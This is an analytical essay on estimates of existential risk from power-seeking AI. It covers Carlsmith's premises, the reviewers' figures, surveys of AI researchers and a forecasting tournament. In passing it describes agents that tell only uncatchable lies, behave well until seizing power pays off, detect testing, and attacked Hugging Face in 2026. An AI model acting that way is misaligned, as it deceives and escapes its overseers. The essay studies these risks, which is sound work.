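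Another objection is that misaligned AI would not sell. If developers can't stop household robots from killing cats, probably nobody will buy the robots. Carlsmith agrees that obviously misaligned agents will not sell, but he worries about useful ones that pass their tests. As an analogy, he imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, smarter than people, that scientists keep in a laboratory and reward with food and entertainment for designing vaccines and business strategies. Even if people suspected that the chimpanzees would seize power given the chance, someone would want their help with the next pandemic or election, and the chimpanzees would gradually end up working in places where they had that chance.

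### From a trillion dollars to everyone

A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Smaller failures would probably come first, and the strongest reason to doubt that agents will do this much damage is that people would heed those warnings. Carlsmith expects such warnings but doubts that they will be enough. Developers may recognise a problem without being able to solve it. If they penalise an agent for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they cannot catch. More capable agents will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would detect, so the warnings may become rarer even if nobody has fixed the cause.

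He compares this with climate change, where a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s and the problem is still getting worse. One reviewer, a software engineer at an AI research team, objected that almost anyone can emit carbon but only a few organisations will be able to build these agents. The objection is fair while capable developers remain few, but Carlsmith expects their number to grow.

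Going from there to disempowering everyone is a very large step. The agents would need money, computers and secrecy, and inventing new weapons takes laboratories and materials that people might notice. People would also have other AI systems helping to defend them. Carlsmith notes that several countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents and that societies have largely left human cloning alone, so a frightening failure might lead to bans that now look politically impossible. He still gives this step 40%, partly because safe methods may cost more or work less well than risky ones. In that case careful developers, and the AI systems defending them, would fall behind careless developers. A misaligned agent might also behave well for years after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk.

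The last premise is partly a question of ethics. Someone could argue that the AI systems that displaced humanity would be wise or happy enough for the future to be no worse. Carlsmith doesn't expect intelligence to bring good values, since a program built to lose at chess will not start trying to win as it gets smarter. He allows that humanity may one day be right to share power with AI, but his 95% estimate is for the case where humanity loses power without having chosen to.

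### How far the total moves

Because the total is a product, doubling the probability of any one premise doubles the total. If alignment difficulty rises from 40% to 80%, the total rises from 5% to 10%, and if disempowerment also rises to 80%, the total reaches 21%. Lowering both to 10% gives a total of 0.3%. None of these values is unreasonable for either premise, so changing these two estimates can move the total by a factor of 64.

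Carlsmith reports that his own estimate was similarly unstable. His low and high values for the premises gave totals of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI that do not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the individual premises.

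### Where the reviewers parted

Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to review the report and give their own estimates. It later paid Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to put the same questions to a group of superforecasters, who gave their final answers in May 2023. The reviewers stated their own totals, which do not always equal the product of the probabilities they gave the premises.

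| Reviewer (all figures in %) | Feasible | Incentives | Alignment hard | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
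| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

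Another anonymous reviewer, a computer scientist, gave less than 0.001%, but some of the answers behind that figure are ambiguous. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave at least 77% on a shorter version of the argument.

Thorstad's total is over 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. A factor of 400 comes from alignment difficulty, a factor of 80 from disempowerment, and a factor of about 7 from the other four premises combined. Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that any disempowerment would be permanent. Garfinkel, who gave the next lowest figure for alignment difficulty, thought it might be easy in practice to select agents that do not seek power.

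Wallace and the anonymous engineer both estimated the risk at 2%, but for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build such agents by 2070, but thought that misaligned ones would probably do terrible damage. The engineer was nearly sure that someone would build them and that alignment would be hard, but expected people to catch the failures early. If both became certain that the agents were feasible and kept their other numbers, the engineer's estimate would rise only to 2.5%, while Wallace's would rise to 17%.

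Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance that misaligned agents cause a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 14%. Given that damage, he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 38%, and they put it at 2%. So they broadly share his view of how AI might go badly wrong, but disagree with him about whether people would recover. Carlsmith replied that their written arguments had not changed his view much, and that the gap on the last premise has more to do with ethics than with forecasting. That is reasonable, but replacing their 40% on that premise with his 95% would still leave the product of their medians at only 0.5%.

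At the other extreme, Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, doubts that much time would pass between a serious failure and a fatal one. He expects some abilities to arrive abruptly. An AI system that has done 90% of the reasoning needed to design lethal nanomachines cannot do 90% of the damage, but one that finishes the design might kill everybody at once. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually start out bad and improve. The first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and years passed before one could cross the Atlantic. But he found it plausible that a larger model might reason so much better than its predecessor that the change would be sudden in practice. This disagreement explains much of the gap between 5% and 77%, because people can learn from smaller disasters only if those happen before a fatal one.

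### Whether to multiply at all

Soares also thought that his own 77% was probably too low, because of what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People are reluctant to assign any claim a probability of 95% or 99%, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower overall probability, whatever the subject. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, and twelve multiply to 28%.

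People also find it hard to assume that the earlier premises are true and work out what that implies. As an invented example, suppose alignment is equally likely to be a hard problem or an easy one. If it is hard, a costly failure is 90% likely, and such a failure is 90% likely to grow out of control. If it is easy, both figures are 10%. Someone who doesn't know which is true would put each step at 50% and might multiply them to get 25%. But a costly failure would be strong evidence that the problem is hard, so the second step should be put at 82%, which makes the right answer 41%.

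There are signs of this in the reviews. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their median for all six premises being true was 1%. (Medians need not multiply exactly even if every forecaster is consistent, so the second case is weaker evidence.)

Carlsmith tried to check for the problem by cutting the argument to three premises, and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). As he says, this proves little, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version. The comparison with Soares is more informative. Soares put 85%, 95% and 95% on the same three premises, which gives 77%, so the number of premises cannot explain the gap between their estimates.

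Lifland objected that listing what must go wrong makes safety look like the default. One could equally list what must go right, such as developers solving alignment in time and careless competitors holding back. Carlsmith did restate his premises in positive terms, but mostly by subtracting each probability from 100%, which can't reveal an inconsistency. Estimating the two lists separately would be a better test. If someone's estimates came to a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 40% chance of avoiding it, they would know that at least one of the lists was misleading.

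*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in a 2023 Open Philanthropy essay contest, tries to add up many routes to catastrophe instead of following one. It starts from a 26% chance of an AI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070, and divides this among sixteen kinds of future according to how intense the competition is, how fast AI improves, whether one system or several dominate, and whether the systems are aligned. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at about 6%. Carlsmith's figure is 8%, assuming that the agents he describes are feasible. The two figures corroborate each other less than they seem to, because the 26% is a roughly adjusted figure from an online forecasting site and the other inputs are the writers' guesses. The essay adds another 6% for catastrophes without loss of control, such as a nuclear war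 that AI makes more likely, and Carlsmith's premises were never meant to cover those.

The opposite complaint is that a chain of plausible steps makes a weak argument look more precise than it is. Readers may accept each premise because they can't rule it out, and then trust the final number too much. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt, writing that the whole picture seems like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He adds that most of the people he discusses these questions with already share his concern about AI risk. The premises are also loosely worded, since the report doesn't define how strong an incentive has to be or what counts as "much harder".

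Both complaints can be true, since a method can give answers that are too low on average and also very noisy. The noise seems to damage the total more. Nobody can reliably tell a 40% premise from a 20% one here, and being wrong by that factor of two on three premises, in the same direction, changes the total eightfold. The individual premises remain more useful, because people have to say what they disagree about when they estimate each one. Without them, the superforecasters' 1% would have looked like general scepticism about AI.

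### A factoring with fewer steps

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) instead consider the risk conditional on transformative AI, meaning machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. This is more demanding than Carlsmith's definition, which only requires agents to excel at some tasks that bring power. Under their approach, the overall risk is roughly the chance that transformative AI arrives multiplied by the chance of doom if it does.

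Growiec and Prettner then expect AI to take over the most important decisions almost regardless of alignment. One reason is instrumental convergence, and the other is economic competition. A firm that lets AI decide can cut costs and act faster than one that waits for human approval, which pushes everyone to hand over control. Carlsmith counts only power that AI systems take in ways their designers did not intend, and Levinstein had criticised his report for paying too little attention to the possibility that people would give them power willingly. Growiec and Prettner do not regard the takeover itself as a disaster, since in their best scenario a benevolent AI runs a fast-growing economy for people's benefit. But they expect the takeover to be irreversible, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the AI is aligned when it happens.

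This scheme avoids multiplying a long series of probabilities, but it leaves out much of what the superforecasters relied on. If takeover is final, people have little chance to suffer a trillion-dollar failure, learn from it and recover. The scheme is better suited to the question its inventors mainly ask, which is how much a planner acting for humanity should pay to reduce the risk. They find that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on safety, and that the planner may prefer not to build transformative AI if the risk cannot be brought to zero. Whether the right number is 1% or 10% matters less to the spending decision than one might expect.

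### The premises after 2025 and 2026

Recent progress bears most directly on the premises about feasibility and incentives. In 2021 Carlsmith could not tell whether GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, did anything like planning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 divided a multi-day project among themselves. It is debatable whether they met his whole definition, but it would now be odd to put the probability of anyone building such agents by 2070 at 10% or 25%. Aschenbrenner, who gave 25%, was by 2024 among those predicting that transformative AI would arrive in 2027. Growiec and Prettner list his forecast alongside others that range from 2027 to 2047.

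Companies already compete to sell AI agents, so the incentives look nearly as certain. A cautious person might still leave a few percent for the chance that another design proves more useful by the time fully capable planning agents are possible. Setting both premises to 100% and keeping the other four at their 2021 values gives an overall estimate of 9.9%.

But those values should probably change. If capable agents arrive in the 2020s, one of them could cause a disaster at any time in the roughly forty years before 2070, and researchers will have had less time to prepare. The evidence on alignment is mixed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists as a precondition that some systems know whether they are in training or in use, and leading models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. Models that acted recklessly in tests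 were also attractive enough to release, much as Carlsmith feared. But Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a simulation of the same incident.

The damage so far is far below a trillion dollars. The summer's breakouts look like the warnings that Carlsmith expected. Companies responded quickly by locking down their systems, and OpenAI also paused some work. It is too early to say whether that response was adequate.

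There is hardly any new evidence on disempowerment, where the reviewers' answers ranged from 0.5% to 95%. The Hugging Face agents' attack died down without anyone having to overpower them, so it shows very little about whether people could stop agents that persisted.

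## Two large surveys of AI researchers

Carlsmith and his reviewers were a few dozen people, many of whom had thought about AI risk for years, unlike most AI researchers. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to about 20,000 AI researchers, and 2,778 answered questions about the future of their field. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something comparably bad. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines that followed in January were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The survey question, however, also covered outcomes comparably bad to extinction.

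### Four questions about the worst outcomes

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) drew its sample from people who had recently published at one of five major AI conferences or in a leading machine learning journal. The team wrote individually to everyone whose address they could find and paid respondents about $50 each. About 15% of those contacted took part, between 5 and 24 October.

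Each respondent received one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause and the time limit.

| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
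| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answer to the first question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. The means for the other two questions were within a few percentage points of that.

Of the three questions, the one about control is closest to the subject of misaligned AI. Its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for AI advances in general. It should not be higher, because losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. But people mostly answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. That share was 47% for the general question and 51% for the control question, a gap that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger comes from losing control,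 or they may have paid little attention to the stated cause. We can't determine which from the answers, so we also can't determine how much of the 5% concerns misalignment.

Grace and colleagues also asked all respondents a broader question. Respondents were told to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it 10% or more. The format probably held these numbers down, because respondents had to take every point they gave to "extremely bad" away from another outcome. Otherwise, one would expect higher numbers than for the extinction questions, since respondents were assuming very capable machines and could count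 other kinds of disaster.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5% or more, because a 5% chance within a hundred years implies at least 5% for all time. Grace also concedes that nobody can tell how many respondents were thinking of literal extinction. Some wrote comments about other disasters, and extinction itself may account for only a small share of the probability. The newspapers had left out the second half of the question.

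Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, though 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. Respondents were also fairly sceptical about power-seeking, the mechanism at the centre of Carlsmith's argument. When Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043, taking action to gain power was the only one with a median answer below an even chance. But 54% gave one of the two highest ratings of importance to the problem of advanced AI delivering exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. While 57% thought this problem harder than others in AI, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. More than half (55%) thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

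### A view from 2023

AI Impacts had run almost the same survey in 2016 and 2022, so the results can be compared over time. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the combined forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of machines beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome nevertheless fell from 14% to 9%, and the median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. The sample had expanded from two conferences to six venues, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as everyone else.

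Researchers' views may have changed more since the 2023 survey, whose respondents had not seen AI agents work for days or break into other companies' servers. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. They do not seem to have appeared.

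The 2023 answers therefore remain the standard comparison. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares them with the answers of 241 language models to the first extinction question. The models' 10% estimate adds little independent evidence, because the models were trained on text in which people argue about this question, some of it presumably about the survey itself.

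### Who chose to answer

Since about 85% of the researchers did not respond, those who did might be unusually worried. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected within hours that many researchers are not very concerned about AI risk and may never have opened the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation and suspected that other busy people had done the same, which would make the respondents more junior. She also told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

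AI Impacts had tried to prevent the first problem by describing the topic in its invitation as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. If the questions had put off unworried people, many of them should have left partway through, but 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. AI Impacts calculated that the median would still be 5% even if all the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been the least worried. Seniority made little difference to the answers, which partly answers Mitchell's point.

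The answers of respondents who had hardly thought about the subject are a better check. These people said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had come up in conversation a few times at most. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, and their median was also 5%. Safety specialists give much higher figures, with a median of 25% in a February 2026 survey of safety leaders, but there can't have been many of them in the sample, because only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest of theirs.

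Grace and colleagues also looked up details of people who had not responded. Women were about a third less likely to take part than average and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People with a first degree from Asia were also somewhat less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate.

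These checks make it very unlikely that the median was 5% because researchers who were already very worried about AI skewed the sample. They don't rule out a more ordinary difference between people who answer surveys about the future and people who don't, and even a modest difference could move the median. On the broader question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If only 48% of the researchers who did not respond would have done so, the share among all researchers would be 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 48% = 49.5%, and the median would drop below 5%.

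A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues suggests that such shifts do happen. The team asked researchers from two of the same conferences about the same five outcomes, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues. The response rate was about 20%, slightly higher than AI Impacts achieved. So the typical researcher's estimate might be a few per cent, and the difference between 2% and 5% may not mean much.

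### Framing and wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to participate after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

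Dietterich's description fits the broader question, which has the assumption built in, but not the three extinction questions as AI Impacts worded them. A respondent who thought such machines impossible could have answered 0% to any of those three. Their means were higher than the broader question's, so the assumption can't be what made the answers alarming. As for van Erven's complaint, one of the three did name a mechanism, though only in very broad terms, and it had the highest median.

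Both men also worried about where the survey directs attention. Van Erven feared, like the critics of the Statement on AI Risk, that talk of extinction would distract from more urgent harms. Dietterich would rather have seen a careful analysis of each risk than a collection of guesses, and he doubted that many respondents had done one before answering. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers consider the risk real. A survey can cover both extinction and more urgent harms, and AI Impacts asked half of its respondents about dangers such as misinformation and inequality before it mentioned extinction.

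Some critics link the survey's framing to its funding. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, helped to pay for the survey, as did other funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace answers that funding for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents in order to reduce bias. That is a fair answer to a charge of dishonesty, but a weaker one to the milder suggestion that people who have spent years on a question will, regardless of funding, choose words that make it sound natural.

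The survey itself supplies better evidence that wording matters. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others were given a set of dates and asked for the probability at each, and their answers implied 34 years. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a larger difference. The combined forecast for a 50% chance that machines could do every job was 2116, nearly seventy years after the forecast for every task, though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. *AI Impacts Survey*, an online commentary on the results, has the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

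Grace and colleagues can't fully explain this gap. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering the question about all jobs. Imagining a robot surgeon may well make someone more cautious about other jobs.

By comparison, the answers about extinction were fairly stable, with medians between 5% and 10% across four wordings. But all four asked for a percentage, and a different format might have changed the answers more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave probabilities of extinction from AI almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as dying by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and had to answer in the form "1 in X".

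AI Impacts doubts that its respondents had tiny numbers in mind. A researcher who believed the risk was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would have put 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave answers well above 5%, and it would be strange if they also meant a tiny risk. One would expect researchers who had thought a lot about the subject to have corrected such a mistake, but their figures were similar to or somewhat higher than those of the others.

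This seems right about people who hold a definite view and express it badly. I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 less convincing about people who had no definite view before the question appeared, and who may have picked 5% as a conventional way to write "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

### Whether knowing the field helps

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that specialists in other fields have often forecast badly. Some of the respondents' technical forecasts also look poor now. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem, an order that now looks badly wrong. Nine months after the survey, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

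Still, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts expected too little, but superforecasters and the public expected even less. That is a reason to listen to researchers about how fast AI will advance. But the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how companies and governments respond, and there is no reason to think that someone who trains image classifiers knows more about that than a historian or a civil servant.

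Grace claims less for the survey than the headlines did. She argues that it shows some people who work in AI do worry about extinction. People used to say that nobody in the field did, which would be reassuring if it were true, and whether the median is 2% or 10% hardly matters for showing that it is false.

### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities was a mistake, because it treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

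The UCL team (O'Donovan and colleagues) identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. The team analysed 4,260 completed surveys, 77% of them from people in universities or research organisations. It gives a response rate of 7.6%, which corresponds to everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which corresponds to the surveys in the final analysis, and criticises the team for not reporting any effort to measure non-response bias. The team accepts that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

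No single worry dominated the 3,718 answers to the open question. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and coded the rest by hand, assigning each answer up to three.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
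| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% for existential risk is about 126 people. When the first results came out in April 2025, Tech Brew (2025) quoted the team's complaint that the range of researchers' views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence, and to worry about how people will use it.

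The 3.4% depends partly on how the team categorized the answers. One answer filed under alignment and control was about making "increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" without knowing whether it serves our interests, which is close to what people who fear loss of control worry about. Adding that category and disempowerment to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, about the same as misinformation. But grouping worries about what people do with AI also raises their share. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so these worries are far more common however the answers are grouped.

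Respondents' concerns varied widely with their expectations about the technology. About half (51%) agreed that AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, is inevitable. They were about five times as likely as those who disagreed to worry about existential risk or alignment, and only a fifth as likely to worry about hype. The 51% figure is in some tension with the conclusion that researchers see AI as a normal technology, although the UCL team let each respondent decide what "AGI" meant. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed experts to find the reasons for such differences in concern.

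### How both results can be true

The UCL survey's findings are compatible with the earlier survey's, because a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as the main worry. For example, a researcher who thinks there is a 95% chance that humanity keeps control of AI might worry more about misinformation after watching a faked video spread through a local election.

AI Impacts' respondents did much the same. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. The two samples seem to have held similar opinions, but the teams asked about different parts of them. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* makes this difference explicit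 by presenting its answers as useful for understanding current perceptions of risk, not for prediction.

A stronger version of the challenge is that researchers who write 5% may not really believe it. A 5% chance that everyone dies amounts, on average, to about 400 million deaths, far more than anyone expects from misinformation, so someone who worried in proportion to expected harm would surely name extinction first.

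Some respondents are probably not very confident in the 5% estimate. But people seldom worry in proportion to expected harm, and they tend to think more about what is happening now or what they might be able to change. Some may also have had in mind disempowerment, or a disaster centuries away, since most of the 2023 respondents were given no time limit. The UCL result is a reason to treat the 5% as a tentative opinion, but not to replace it with 3.4%, which is a share of answers rather than a probability.

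### Slowing down

Neither survey measures researchers' views since the incidents of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 39% a faster one.

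Opinion may have moved a long way. But respondents who chose a slower pace as the most hopeful did not necessarily support a slowdown, and a majority means little unless we know how many researchers answered and how they were selected. Neither a majority in the survey nor a signature on the Statement on AI Risk can be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

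## The 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which later set up the LEAP panel, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It was meant to improve on the surveys of AI researchers, who answered alone, never had to defend their figures and gained nothing by being right. The tournament's 169 participants argued with one another for months and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. Their forecasts were still far apart at the end. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3%. The forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

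### How to reward a forecast about 2100

The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risks with the institute. The superforecasters had earned that label in a 2015 study or come top in later contests run by Good Judgment, the company that also supplied the reviewers of Carlsmith's premises. The institute found the experts through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk. About 30 of them specialised in AI, and the rest in nuclear weapons, biology and other fields.

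*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster science is worth its dangers, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined an online team made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers after discussion. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and participants again debated and revised their forecasts. Finally, everyone saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could change their answers once more. The tournament had 59 questions, many with separate deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them.

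The organisers can wait for questions about 2024 or 2030 to resolve and then pay the most accurate forecasters. This does not work for questions about 2100, when most of the participants will be dead, or for extinction, which would leave nobody to collect a prize. A forecaster who cared only about the money would therefore put the risk of extinction at zero. For this reason, *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which proposed a new generation of tournaments, called for methods suited to long-term debates. Such debates tend to stall because nobody has a reliable way to weigh the competing claims.

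The organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. Suppose a participant thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. She enters 10% as her own forecast, then predicts what the median superforecaster and the median expert will say, perhaps 2% and 8%. At the end of the tournament, the organisers score her on how close these two predictions are to the actual medians, and her own 10% forecast doesn't affect her score.

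Reciprocal scoring asks people to predict the considered answer of a well-informed group, in the hope that they will study much the same evidence as people who must predict the event itself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to either reciprocal scoring or ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. But the experiment could only use questions whose answers were known soon enough to check. The method also rewards people for predicting the group's mistakes when everyone shares them.

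Participants could also earn bonuses for written arguments that persuaded others, provided they predicted other people's forecasts well too.

### What they forecast

The medians for AI-caused catastrophe and extinction come from Rose Hadshar's account of the results, which she wrote with the institute. Catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive.

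| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI specialists | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI specialists | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The figures include misuse but leave out disempowerment without mass death, which the surveys of AI researchers had counted.

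Dividing the medians gives a rough idea of where the two groups part. By 2100, extinction is about 18% as likely as a catastrophe for the superforecasters and 25% as likely for the AI specialists. So their long-run disagreement is mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity in the first place. (By 2050 the shares are 4% and 22%, so the superforecasters seem to have thought that an early catastrophe would leave many more survivors.)

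The superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear war to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but five times as likely to cause extinction. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The median expert estimated a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster's estimates were 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pandemics, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is and has little to do with machine learning.

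Individual estimates varied enormously around the medians. Among superforecasters who gave a non-zero probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. David Thorstad's 0.00002%, extreme among Carlsmith's reviewers, would not have put him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI specialists' estimates were spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. Fifteen experts on existential risk in general agreed most closely, but their estimates still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

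Williams also warns that the experts do not represent their fields, because the institute deliberately sought some with an interest in existential risk. Readers of the institute's announcement pointed out that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met, although he saw only a small part of the tournament. The AI specialists' 3% is therefore the view of about 30 people who had published or worked on AI risk in some form and were willing to spend months on the tournament, and it shouldn't be taken for the view of people who build AI systems.

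### The reasons each side wrote down

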